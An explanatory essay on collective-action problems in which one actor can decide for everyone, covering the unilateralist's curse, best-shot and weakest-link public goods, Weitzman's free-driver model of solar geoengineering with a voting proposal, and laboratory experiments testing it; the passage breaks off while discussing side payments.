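# When one actor can decide for everyone: best-shot global bads, the free-driver problem and the unilateralist's curse

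## How to recognise a case in which one actor decides for everyone

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler in the Australian colony of Victoria, asked his family in England to send him some rabbits to hunt on his estate. Twenty-four arrived in Melbourne on Christmas Day. Within three years there were thousands, and in 1865 Austin told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his own land. Their descendants spread by about 100 kilometres a year, faster than any other introduced mammal on record, and after fifty years they occupied an area thirteen times the size of their native range in the Iberian Peninsula. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, put the cost to Australian farming at about $200 million a year. Of the 62 rabbits they sampled across the mainland, 57 belonged to one genetic group, whose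 ancestry pointed to the part of south-west England that Austin's rabbits came from.

Other landowners had no say in this, and none of them could have prevented it by keeping rabbits off their own land. Economists and philosophers have studied situations like this, in which a single person, company or state can bring about an outcome that affects everyone. Possible present-day examples include cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere, publishing a dangerous scientific finding, and releasing a powerful AI model for anyone to copy. Two analyses explain why such things happen too often. In one, the actor who wants the most of something cheap sets its level for everyone. Economists call that actor a free driver. In the other, many well-meaning actors judge the same initiative, and the one who overrates it most goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's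 Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this second pattern the unilateralist's curse and used Austin as an example.

Alves and colleagues count more than 90 importations of rabbits to Australia before Austin's, starting with five domestic rabbits on the First Fleet in 1788. At least 30% of those ended in a release into the wild, but none started an invasion. This complicates the version of the story in which Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, many people could have introduced them, and Austin did. The earlier animals were mostly domestic, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, whereas Austin's had wild ancestry and probably coped better outdoors. When Austin reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm", seventy years of experience supported him, but he was wrong. Such cases differ from most shared problems because the ninety harmless importations did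 nothing to reduce the effect of the one that started an invasion.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war. Ocean fish stocks don't qualify, because a caught fish is gone, and neither do satellite networks, because their owners can exclude people. A public bad is a harm that nobody can escape and that is no lighter for one person because others suffer it too. Both are extreme kinds of externality, which is any effect of an action on people other than the one who chose it. An actor who considers only how an action affects them ignores its externalities.

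A familiar worry about shared goods is that free riders will enjoy them and leave others to provide them. Blomquist and colleagues apply this worry to AI companies, arguing that each has a reason to do too little about safety because the company that takes a safety measure bears the burden while everyone benefits.

How bad the problem gets depends on how individual contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three possibilities in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the strength of the wall depends on all the work that goes into it, contributions add up. If attackers will come over the lowest stretch, only the smallest contribution counts, which is the weakest-link rule. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, everyone gets the protection of the largest single contribution, which is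 the best-shot rule. Three people who contribute 1, 2 and 5 therefore produce 8, 1 or 5, and the rules also differ in whose behaviour makes a difference:

| Rule | Contributions of 1, 2 and 5 | The 5 becomes 6 | The 1 becomes 2 | A fourth actor adds 0 | A fourth actor adds 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| Weakest-link (smallest) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-shot (largest) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

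The last two columns matter most for what follows. Under the best-shot rule a newcomer can raise the total and can never lower it. Under the weakest-link rule a newcomer can lower it and can never raise it. Real systems often mix the rules, as Varian notes. (So did the rabbits: a few local populations from other releases survive around Sydney.)

The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods along the same lines in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary written after the Bali climate conference, gives an example of each class. Deflecting an asteroid takes a "single best effort" by one capable country. Eradicating smallpox took every country, since the disease could have come back from any place that failed to contain it; the last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. Slowing climate change depends on the aggregate effort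 of all countries.

The commentary argues that the incentive to stop the asteroid would be so strong that one country would pay for the whole effort, making international cooperation unnecessary. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, is less sure that single-effort goods will be provided without cooperation, because leaders would still prefer that another capable country pay.

A calculation in the style of Varian's model suggests that both are right, about different stakes. Take five countries facing a common danger. Let $x$ be the largest effort any of them makes, and let the chance of success be $1-e^{-x}$, so that each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. Success is worth 2 to each country, and each unit of effort lowers the payoff of the country making it by 1. A country acting alone for its own benefit adds effort until $2e^{-x}=1$, which gives $x=0.69$ and a 50%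 chance of success. If the benefit to all five is counted, effort is worth adding until $10e^{-x}=1$, which gives $x=2.30$ and a 90% chance. At $x=0.69$, the country that acts ends up with $2\times0.5-0.69=0.31$ and each of the other four gets 1, so every country would prefer that another one act.

If success is instead worth 1,000 to each country, as it might be with an asteroid approaching, a country acting alone aims for a 99.9% chance of success, close to the 99.98% that would be best for the group. Waiting saves it about 7 if another country acts, but leaves it 992 worse off if none does. Free riding on a best-shot good is a serious problem when the good is moderately valuable to each actor, and a small one when survival depends on it.

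### What changes when the contribution is a harm

A best-shot bad harms everyone, and the actor who does the most of the harmful activity sets the size of the harm. No one has to provide a shared benefit, so the harm isn't delayed by actors waiting for each other to act. Suppose three actors do 1, 2 and 5 units of the activity, so that everyone suffers a harm of 5. If the two more careful actors stop entirely, whatever they lose by stopping, everyone still suffers a harm of 5.

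Preventing such a harm is exactly equivalent to a weakest-link task. Suppose each actor can contribute at most 10 to the harm, and an actor's restraint is the amount they refrain from contributing. If three actors' restraints are 9, 8 and 5, the safety everyone enjoys is the smallest of these, 5, which is also 10 minus the largest contribution to the harm. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a conflict in which attackers face a best-shot rule and defenders a weakest-link rule. When everyone has the same stake, only one attacker is active, and the model does not determine which one. Kovenock and Roberson quote the IRA's statement, "We only have to be lucky once," issued after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher.

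Weakest-link goods are supposed to be easy to provide, though this advantage mostly does not apply here. If my stretch of a protective wall is the lowest, neglecting it exposes me as well as you, so I cannot rely on your effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) tested this in the laboratory. Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When subjects moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory; when they chose simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

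But the reasoning assumes that everyone wants the wall. In Varian's model, the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable a weakest-link system is. If the actors are identical, this does no harm, and they can reach the best outcome for the group however many they are. If one actor gains from the harmful activity or believes it is harmless, that actor sees no benefit in restraint, and everyone else's safety drops to whatever level that actor chooses. Varian notes that even when all the actors want restraint, a weakest-link task has many stable outcomes, from full effort by everyone to none. Holding back is worthwhile only for an actor who expects the others to hold back too.

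### Three causes of excess

Too much of a best-shot bad can come about in three ways, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

The actors may want different things. A hot country and a cold country can agree on every fact about the climate and still prefer different temperatures. If cooling is cheap, the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled this as the free-driver case. More research will not settle the disagreement, because it doesn't come from a mistake. The countries have to bargain, compensate one another, or accept some rule about whose preference counts.

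The actors may also want the same thing but disagree about whether an initiative would achieve it. In the unilateralist's curse, each actor estimates the initiative's value to the common good, with some random error. The average estimate may be about right, but the highest one, which leads to action, is likely to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues stress that no one in their model is selfish or biased towards acting. The initiative is taken too often because the most optimistic actor decides, much as the bidder who most overestimates the prize wins an auction. Sharing evidence and deferring to the group both help. The threat of a fine does little, because actors who expect to do no harm don't expect to be fined.

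The last possibility is that the gain is private and the harm shared. A factory owner may know exactly how much damage the smoke does and be right that the factory is profitable. The remedy is to make the owner pay for the damage. In Varian's model, an actor who values success at $v_1$, and pays $c_1$ per unit of effort to raise its probability $P$, stops at $v_1P'(x)=c_1$. If that actor must pay a fine of $v_2$, the other party's loss, whenever the system fails, the stopping point moves to $(v_1+v_2)P'(x)=c_1$. This level of effort is best for the two parties combined if the fined actor has the lower cost per unit of effort.

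The factory owner and the free driver are easy to confuse because both impose something on unwilling neighbours. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the actor would be happy to have the gain without the shared effect. The factory owner would be happy to make the same profit without the smoke, but a country that cools the planet wants the cooling itself, so cleaner technology will not end the dispute.

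Telling honest error from self-interest is harder, because anyone can appeal to the common good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can block what the others want. They treat this as the same problem as the curse, but in reverse. Some vetoes presumably reflect national interest and others a different estimate of what the resolution would achieve. In 2011 the United States defended its veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the text would impede peace talks. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the veto was motivated by that estimate or by national interest.

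### Five questions to ask of a case

1. **Can one actor do it alone?** If the outcome takes many contributions, neither the free-driver analysis nor the curse applies. It is worth asking the reverse as well, whether one actor alone can block it.
2. **Can others undo it?** Bostrom and colleagues argue that reversible actions have the same problem in a milder form. Someone must pay for the undoing, damage may build up before anyone notices, and the two sides may end up in a tug-of-war.
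3. **How many are able?** Each extra actor adds a chance that someone goes ahead. The count is easy to get wrong. In the 1970s perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works and kept it quiet, until the staff of *The Progressive*, a magazine, pieced the mechanism together and printed it.
4. **Are their judgements independent?** Twenty actors who all rely on the same report are closer to one judge than to twenty. The curse is then weaker than the headcount suggests, but a mistake in the report will mislead all of them at once, and a vote will not catch it.
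5. **Are they aiming at the common good?** If so, look for differing estimates. If not, look for differing wants or for a private gain.

Austin's rabbits easily pass the first three tests. One landowner was enough to cause the harm, and nobody has undone it. University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* describes effects that persist despite rabbit-proof fences and the deliberate introduction of the myxoma virus. The 90 earlier importations show that many other people were able to release rabbits. The results of the other two tests are less clear than the usual account implies. Settlers had all watched the same harmless rabbits for decades, so their judgements were probably far from independent, and Austin may have differed from the others more in his animals than in his optimism. He also wanted rabbits to shoot, so private gain played a part alongside an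 honest mistake. The case is a clear best-shot bad but a poor example of the pure unilateralist's curse.

Ordinary carbon emissions fail the first question, even though their harm is global, lasting and imposed on countries that never agreed to it. Concentrations in the atmosphere depend on the sum of everyone's emissions. In 2007, by the estimate in Resources, even the United States and China were each responsible for no more than a quarter of the problem, and Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro could do as they liked without noticeably affecting the climate. Even a government that estimates the damage perfectly will emit too much if most of the damage falls abroad, so advising it to distrust its own judgement would achieve nothing. It needs a reason to cut emissions that holds when others are tempted not to. In Anomaly's account, the treaty protecting the ozone layer supplied such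 a reason through trade sanctions on countries that stayed out.

Deliberate cooling would involve the same atmosphere and the same governments, but one government could decide for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that can each release sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the Earth's average temperature falls by almost a degree.

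## Predicting the outcome when actors want different things

Suppose the twenty nations in that example agree about what the aerosols would do and differ only in how much cooling they want. The outcome then depends on those preferences and on what each nation would have to pay.

### How a low price became a worry

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight away from it, and economists at first saw its low price as good news. Schelling (1996), in *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering*, pointed out that cutting emissions requires governments to regulate how whole populations behave, whereas a stratospheric programme would need nothing from ordinary people. Governments would only have to decide what to do, how much of it to do, and how to split the cost. Schelling thought this might immensely simplify climate policy, since governments have long experience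 of sharing costs.

Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, pointed out that geoengineering might cost so little that countries would not need to share the cost. Let $B_1$ be the benefit to the country that gains most from cooling, $B_2$ the benefit to the next, and so on, and let $C$ be the cost of the whole project. If $B_1>C$, some country will probably do it. It need not be the country that gains most, because any country whose benefit exceeds $C$ would go ahead if it expected no one else to. If $C$ is larger than any single country's benefit, a group might still pay together, but doing nothing is also a stable outcome, meaning no country would gain by changing its choice alone.

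The figures Barrett collected leave some doubt about whether the condition holds. He used an estimate that climate change would cost the United States about $2.5 billion a year. Offsetting all the world's greenhouse gas emissions would cost $8 billion a year on one estimate, and cancelling the warming expected by 2100 would cost $1 billion a year on another. The United States would gain from acting alone at the second price but not at the first, unless there were other benefits. The group behind the $1 billion estimate also expected the particles to block ultraviolet light, with health benefits to Americans worth more than ten times the cost. In *Climate engineering reconsidered*, Barrett and several co-authors were more sceptical, concluding that cooling might not be effective where it was politically feasible, and might not be politically feasible where it was effective.

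*Playing God*, a magazine essay by Wagner and Weitzman (2012), named the free-driver problem. It described the seven billion people who emit carbon dioxide without paying for the damage as free riders, and a country that can afford to cool the planet by itself as a free driver. "Free" refers only to the price the driver pays, since other countries may bear the side effects. Wagner and Weitzman chose sympathetic examples. An Indian security adviser would be failing at the job, they wrote, if he did not at least consider a little extra sulphur to protect the monsoon, and a finance minister in Bangladesh would have to weigh cloud-brightening against the cost of moving tens of millions of people. They argued that governments, which struggle to get each other to act on emissions, would have to coordinate on holding back from geoengineering.

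Barrett's condition predicts whether someone will start but not how far they will go. The essay also leaves a gap by describing the free driver as supplying a global bad, when the cooling might be very good for Bangladesh.

### A good for some and a bad for others

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) coined the word "gob" for something that can be good or bad depending on who receives it and how much of it there already is. Each actor has a preferred level of the gob and welcomes more of it until that level is reached, after which any more makes them worse off. Weitzman's main example was geoengineering. *Agreeing on public goods or bads* (Ansink and Weikard, 2025) uses the return of wolves to Germany and the Netherlands, which conservationists work to encourage and sheep farmers to prevent.

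Let $x_i$ be the amount of cooling that nation $i$ prefers and $y$ the amount that everyone actually gets. Weitzman assumes that the nation's loss rises in a straight line on either side of $x_i$:

$$L_i(y)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,(y-x_i) & \text{if } y\ge x_i\\(1-\lambda)\,(x_i-y) & \text{if } y<x_i\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how bad overshooting is relative to falling short. Weitzman compares falling short to acquitting a guilty person, which is disturbing, and overshooting to punishing an innocent one, which is horrifying. He takes $\lambda$ to be more than a half for geoengineering because he thinks overshooting is probably more dangerous, though he allows that the reverse could be true in some scenarios. With $\lambda=3/4$, a nation's loss is 0.75 if the temperature change overshoots by one degree and 0.25 if it falls one degree short.

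Now take five nations of equal size, A to E, which want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. Assume that cooling costs nothing and that nobody can undo it. At any level below 1.5, nation E can make itself better off by adding more. At 1.5 no nation wants to add anything, and the four that would like less have no way of removing it. The only stable outcome is therefore the highest preferred level:

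$$\tilde y=\max_i x_i=1.5$$

This looks like the best-shot rule because the total cooling equals the most that any one country wants, whichever countries provide it. Physically, the cooling from different countries' particles adds up. But E wants 1.5 degrees in total, so if D has already cooled the planet by 0.8 degrees, E will add only 0.7, and the total will be 1.5 rather than 2.3.

| Nation | Preferred cooling | Loss with no cooling | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 1.5 |
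|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.125 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.975 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.525 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.675 |

Weitzman observes that only the free driver gets what it wants, and that every other nation is worse off than it would be at its own preferred level. In this example the other four are also worse off than if nobody had cooled the planet, including D, which wants more cooling than anyone except E.

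### Why a lopsided vote finds the best level

The middle column of losses comes from a vote under Weitzman's rule, which requires at least a share $\lambda$ of the votes to raise the level but only $1-\lambda$ to lower it. With $\lambda=3/4$, raising the level takes three quarters of the votes and lowering it takes one quarter. Weitzman proves that a level minimises the total of everyone's losses if and only if no other level can beat it under this rule.

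The proof is short enough to give in words and two lines of algebra. Start at any level and raise it very slightly. Let $s$ be the share of people who want more than the current level. Each of them gains $1-\lambda$ per unit of extra cooling. Each of the others already has enough or too much, and loses $\lambda$ per unit. The average gain per unit is

$$s(1-\lambda)-(1-s)\lambda=s-\lambda$$

A small increase therefore helps the group exactly when more than a share $\lambda$ of its members want it. The same reasoning works downwards. If a share $t$ want less than the current level, a small reduction brings an average gain of

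$$t\lambda-(1-t)(1-\lambda)=t-(1-\lambda)$$

which is positive exactly when more than a share $1-\lambda$ want it. So the votes that pass are the ones that reduce the total loss.

The result also holds for large steps. Anyone who would support a large increase would also support a small one, so a large increase never has more supporters than a small one, and the same goes for reductions. The total loss is a sum of V-shaped curves, so it has only one valley, and if no small step reduces it, no large step will either.

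In the example, B, C, D and E would vote to go from zero to 0.2 degrees of cooling, and their 80% is enough to pass the proposal. Only C, D and E would vote to go on to 0.5, and their 60% is not enough. Only A would vote to go back to zero, and its 20% is less than the 25% needed. If E had already cooled the planet by 1.5 degrees before the vote, the other four could easily vote to reduce the cooling. When $\lambda$ is a half, the rule becomes ordinary majority voting, and the outcome is the middle nation's preference, 0.5.

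The result doesn't depend on the exact value of $\lambda$, since any value between 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.2 degrees here. Nations also gain nothing by exaggerating their wishes, as Weitzman notes. If C pretended to want 3 degrees, the count would not change, because C already votes for more than 0.2. If the nations had instead agreed to average their stated wishes, D and E would both have had a reason to inflate theirs.

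Weitzman used the theorem to propose an international assembly, with votes in proportion to population, that would need three quarters of the votes to increase geoengineering and one quarter to reduce it. An executive would carry out its decisions and penalise countries that ignored them, and a court would settle disputes. He chose three quarters "somewhat arbitrarily", and thought a more cautious person might prefer four fifths and a bolder person two thirds.

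In the five-nation example, going from the free driver to the assembly's vote cuts the average loss from 0.675 to 0.14. Nearly all of this improvement comes from stopping E. A complete ban on cooling, which needs no assembly or vote, would achieve 98% of it by cutting the loss to 0.15.

### When the free driver is better than a ban

That conclusion depends on the wishes I would expect in a mildly warmed world, where most nations want little cooling and one wants a lot. Suppose the five nations instead want 0.9, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 degrees, as they might after several more decades of warming. The free driver still sets 1.5, but the average loss falls to 0.18. The loss is 0.315 under a ban and 0.075 under the vote, which sets 1.2. Only the nation that wants 0.9 is worse off at 1.5 degrees than with no cooling. The other four are better off, although all but E would have preferred somewhat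 less cooling.

A simple condition separates the two cases. If $m$ is the average preferred level and $x_{\max}$ the highest, the average loss is $\lambda(x_{\max}-m)$ under the free driver and $(1-\lambda)m$ under a ban. The free driver does better when

$$m>\lambda\,x_{\max}$$

With $\lambda=3/4$, the free driver's choice is better than no cooling only if the average nation wants at least three quarters as much cooling as the keenest one. That threshold is 1.125 in both examples, and only the second meets it, with an average of 1.26 compared with 0.6 in the first. Weitzman mentions in a footnote that society might prefer the free driver's extreme to nothing at all. This point deserves more prominence, because it means that the fact that one country imposed cooling on everyone doesn't show that the world would have been better off without it.

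Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, reach a related result with a much more detailed model of the world economy. They assume that cooling begins when a vulnerable country can credibly threaten to act alone, and they include a 0.5% chance each year that the programme stops permanently, which would let the hidden warming return quickly. Welfare is still higher with geoengineering than without it in their baseline and under a range of other assumptions. It can be lower if a sudden stop is very likely and does great damage even at moderate carbon levels. The free-driver problem arises from how the gain is divided between countries, but they measure a single planner's welfare, which doesn't show how much would go to a hot country and how much to a cold one.

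### What happens when the assumptions fail

Weitzman is unusually frank about his assumptions, saying that he abstracts "heroically – to put it mildly" and has no strong foundation for the loss function. He argues that strong results are scarce in this area and that a simple one gives others something to improve on. That is a fair defence, but it leaves open which assumptions can be relaxed without losing the result.

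The prediction assumes that **cooling is free**. It still holds if cooling has a small cost, but fails if the cost is larger. In the first example, E gains 0.25 for each degree it moves towards its preferred level. If cooling costs 0.2 per degree, E still goes all the way to 1.5, and the average loss, including the cost of cooling, is 0.735. If cooling costs 0.3 per degree, nobody acts and the average loss is only 0.15. The cheaper technology therefore makes the average loss almost five times as large. Heyen and Tavoni (2025), in *Public GoBs*, find more generally that lower costs can reduce welfare when actors' preferences are far apart. When preferences are close, as in the hotter world above, lower costs can raise it. At 0.3 per degree, no nation there would act alone, even though the first 0.9 degrees of cooling would bring the five nations a combined gain of 1.25 per degree, so the free-driver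 problem becomes an ordinary free-rider problem. Hartzmark and Shue cite a price of $10 to $20 billion a year for a full-scale programme, which is small for a large economy but not zero.

Weitzman assumes that nobody can undo the cooling, because reversing it would be difficult. If anyone could reverse it at no cost, he says, there would be no definite outcome. If reversal is possible but costly, actors may waste effort cancelling each other out. Ansink and Weikard work through a case with two actors, one wanting a level of 1 and the other a level of −1, whose costs rise with the square of their efforts. Each pushes one unit in its own direction, so the level stays at zero and each has spent half a unit. Both would gain from an agreement to do nothing. Heyen and Tavoni (2024) review the economic models in *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* and report that counter-geoengineering,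 meaning deliberate action to cancel another country's cooling, can raise or lower welfare.

**Everyone's losses rise at the same rate.** This is the assumption I would worry about most. The result of a vote depends on how many actors want more cooling, not on how badly they want it. Suppose E is losing its coast, so that it loses 2.5 instead of 0.25 for each degree of missing cooling, and everything else in the first example stays the same. The votes don't change, so the assembly still chooses 0.2. The average loss is now 0.725, which is higher than the 0.675 that results if E, the free driver, does as it likes. The best level is 0.8, with an average loss of 0.605. A vote can also produce too much cooling. If cooling would ruin A's harvests, the best level may be zero, but A will be outvoted.

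**Votes are proportional to population.** The example doesn't show the effect of this choice because its five nations have equal populations. If E had 60% of the world's people and the others had 10% each, the vote would set the level at 0.5 instead of 0.2. If A had 30%, it could keep the level at zero indefinitely, since no proposal could reach three quarters without it. India and China each have about a sixth of the world's population, so neither could block an increase alone, but the two together could. A small island state facing the kind of loss just described would have almost no votes.

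The proof assumes that only the amount matters, so that everyone's wishes lie along one scale. It no longer applies once countries care about several effects that don't move together. Wagner and Weitzman themselves suggest that geoengineering might dry out the south-western United States or sub-Saharan Africa, so a government might want the lower temperature but not the change in rainfall.

### Joining, obeying and paying

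All of this assumes that countries accept the result of the vote. Weitzman calls his proposal naive and acknowledges that binding international votes have very few precedents. Penalties may not help much against the country with the strongest reason to defy the vote. Hartzmark and Shue doubt that sanctions would deter a government facing millions of deaths from heat or flooding.

Barrett describes a case in which two countries with the power to decide prevailed over a large majority. In 1998 the World Health Organization asked its 190 members whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus, held in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia wanted to keep its samples. Britain, France, Italy and the United States were undecided, and the other 74 countries that replied all wanted the stocks destroyed. The United States then decided that it also needed to keep its samples. The members agreed by acclamation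 to postpone destruction for three years, and later extended the postponement. Barrett admires the consensus, and inspections did at least make the two holders answerable to the other members. But Russia and the United States kept the virus even though more than nine in ten of the countries that replied had asked for its destruction.

The free driver also has little reason to join. In the original five-nation example, the vote raises E's loss from zero to 0.325, while the combined loss of the other four falls from 3.375 to 0.375. Those four have a reason to sign, but their signatures make no difference. Weitzman answers "I do not have a good answer" to the question of why a country would give up its freedom to act, and asks what the alternatives are. He suggests settling the value of $\lambda$ well before geoengineering becomes a real threat, while countries are still unsure where their interests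 will lie. Settling it then would also make joining more attractive, because a country with an equal chance of being any of the five could expect a loss of 0.675 without the vote and 0.14 with it.

Weitzman nevertheless thinks that free driving may be slightly easier to govern than free riding. Before countries can vote on how far to cut emissions, they have to agree on how to share the burden, and negotiations tend to fail at that step. Cooling is so cheap that there is no comparable burden to divide, so countries can go straight to choosing the level. He admits that the argument is informal. It is most convincing while nobody knows who the free driver will be. Once E knows that it is the free driver, the others will probably have to pay it to accept the vote, and they will again have to settle who pays what. But the sums are more manageable than with emissions, because the other four gain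 3.0 between them and E needs only 0.325 to be no worse off.

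## Testing the free-driver prediction in the laboratory

No country has yet cooled the planet on a large scale, so nobody can check Weitzman's prediction against real events. Economists have instead tested it on students using a public good-or-bad game, in which each player adds to a shared level and players prefer different levels.

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, ran the first of these tests at the University of Bologna. Each player starts every round with 150 tokens and produces between 0 and 15 units, at a cost of 4 tokens per unit. The shared level $G$ is the sum of everyone's units. Players lose 10 tokens for each unit by which $G$ misses their ideal level, in either direction, so a player who wants the level $x$ and produces $g$ units earns

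$$150-4g-10\,|G-x|$$

The ideal levels are 2, 6 and 10, and everyone knows who wants what. In a group of six, two players want each level.

A player who wants 10 gains 10 tokens and pays 4 for each extra unit they produce until $G$ reaches 10. Theory therefore predicts a level of 10, with the two players who want 10 producing all of it. The best level for the group is 6. Going from 6 to 7 would bring those two players 20 tokens in total, but the other four would lose 40 in total, even before counting the cost of producing the unit.

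### The keenest players set the level

Each "player" in Bologna was a team of two students who could chat with each other and had to agree on a number. Abatayo and colleagues chose teams because pairs tend to decide more rationally than individuals, and because countries also decide collectively. The 144 students played ten rounds in groups of two teams and then fifteen in groups of six. The instructions referred only to "production" and didn't mention the climate. In half of the sessions, teams later gained the power to cancel each other's production. In the sessions without that power, groups of six teams produced 9.8 units on average, with the keenest teams making 86% of them.

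| Outcome in a group of six | Level | Tokens for a team that wants 2 | Wants 6 | Wants 10 | Group's earnings, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody produces | 0 | 130 | 90 | 50 | 75% |
| Best level, if the middle teams produce it | 6 | 110 | 138 | 110 | 100% |
| Free driving, as predicted | 10 | 70 | 110 | 130 | 87% |
| Observed | 9.8 | 70 | 109 | 115 | 82% |

Almost all of the gap between predicted and observed earnings was in the free drivers' own earnings. Two of them had to share the work without talking, and they split it evenly in only 37% of cases. The group's total missed 10 units by an average of 1.8.

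The first row of the table weakens any argument for a ban based on this result, because these groups earned more under free driving than they would have by producing nothing. That follows from the numbers Abatayo and colleagues chose. With $\lambda$ at a half, and ignoring production costs, free driving starts to beat a ban when the average wish exceeds 5, and here the teams wanted 6 on average. The teams that wanted 2 would still have much preferred a ban.

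Only six groups of six played without the power to cancel, so the statistical test that found no difference between 9.8 and 10 had little chance of detecting one. *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) reports better evidence from a second laboratory. The experiment kept the same costs and ideal levels but changed most of the rest. At the University of Wyoming, 192 students played as individuals in groups of three, with new partners and a newly drawn role in each of twenty rounds, and were paid for one round picked at random. Players received 100, 150 or 200 tokens, with equal amounts in some groups and unequal amounts in others. In one condition, the best-shot rule replaced the sum.

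| Condition | Units by the player who wants 2 | Wants 6 | Wants 10 | Level (predicted: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth, units add up | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Unequal wealth, units add up | 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Equal wealth, best-shot rule | 2.6 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

With equal wealth, the level matched the prediction exactly, but the keenest players produced only 64% of the units, compared with 86% in Bologna. The other two players produced 3.6 units between them, and the keenest produced almost exactly the number still needed to reach the predicted level. The other two gained nothing by paying for their units, because the keenest player would have produced them anyway.

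Cherry and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their use of strangers and from the chat that Bologna's teams had. Roles may also have mattered, because a Bologna team that wanted a level of 2 kept that target for 25 rounds and had time to learn that its own production was pointless, whereas a Wyoming student might want 2 in one round and 10 in the next. The two designs differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The difference in results affects who pays for the cooling but not the total amount.

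Under the best-shot rule, the keenest players came closer to producing the full 10 units, because other players' units no longer reduced the number they had to produce themselves. The other two players still produced 6.4 units between them, and nearly all of these were wasted.

Abatayo and colleagues guessed that inequality might make free driving worse, because the regions that will suffer most from warming are also the poorest. In Wyoming, unequal wealth instead slightly reduced the level. But even the poorest player could afford all 10 units, so the experiment has no bearing on countries that cannot pay for the technology. Each condition also had only two sessions, and a difference of 0.9 units could easily reflect which students turned up. Groups with unequal wealth earned 82% of the best possible total. Cherry and colleagues give the predicted share as 92.5%, but their payoff formula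 yields 290 tokens out of 346, or 84%, so these groups did about as well as the theory implies.

### The power to cancel made everyone poorer

In the other half of the Bologna sessions, teams could also produce negative units, representing counter-geoengineering, down to −15 each at the same price of 4 tokens. Theory predicts that the two teams that want the most will produce 15 each, the two that want the least will produce −15 each, and the middle teams will produce 3 each. The total of 6 is the right level, but earnings should fall to about 66% of the best possible because so much production cancels out.

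The average level was 5.97, close to the predicted 6, but groups landed on 6 in only 4% of rounds. The level was zero or lower in about 23% of rounds and 15 or higher in about 16%. Groups earned 34% of the best possible total, less than half of what they would have earned if nobody had produced anything. Every type of team earned less than when teams had no means of resisting. Those that wanted a level of 2 earned 33 tokens a round instead of 70, and those that wanted the highest level earned 23 instead of 115. The middle teams were predicted to gain, earning 138, but they earned 67.

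Teams worked against each other less than predicted. Wasted production cost 22% of the best possible earnings, and missing the right level cost 44%. Abatayo and colleagues think the teams at both ends avoided extreme choices to prevent escalation. Every team had to guess the total, and this restraint made it impossible to predict. In groups of two, where each team had only one opponent to predict, missing the level cost only 8%. Practice reduced the misses in the larger groups but did not eliminate them. The design may have caused some of the noise, since unresolved disagreements inside teams affected 16% of outcomes in the larger groups with cancelling and 3% in those without.

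Cherry and colleagues found the same pattern among strangers who played as individuals. Their equally wealthy groups reached an average level of 6.1 units and produced 19 units in both directions combined, where theory predicted 36. Groups that could cancel earned between 25% and 50% of the best possible total, again less than they would have earned by doing nothing. The level also rose with wealth, from 3.6 units in groups with 100 tokens each to 7.8 in groups with 200, although theory predicts 6 in both cases.

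This finding is better supported than the one about unequal wealth because two very different designs agree on it. However, it depends on the assumption that cancelling a unit costs no more than producing one.

### Why paying the free driver helped so little

The losers could also try to pay for restraint, and in the five-nation example they could easily afford it. Heyen and Tavoni report that Bakalova and Belaia reached the same conclusion in 2023 with a theoretical model of coalitions, and that the conclusion held under several changes to the assumptions.

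Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested side payments in a version of the Bologna game where teams could not cancel each other's geoengineering. Their 264 students include 72 from the original sessions, whose data serve as the comparison group, so that group is not a replication. If one team wants a level of 2 and another wants 10, lowering the level from 10 to 2 gains the first team 80 tokens. The second loses 80 but saves 32 in production costs, so it needs 48 to break even. Any payment between 48 and 80 leaves neither team worse off.

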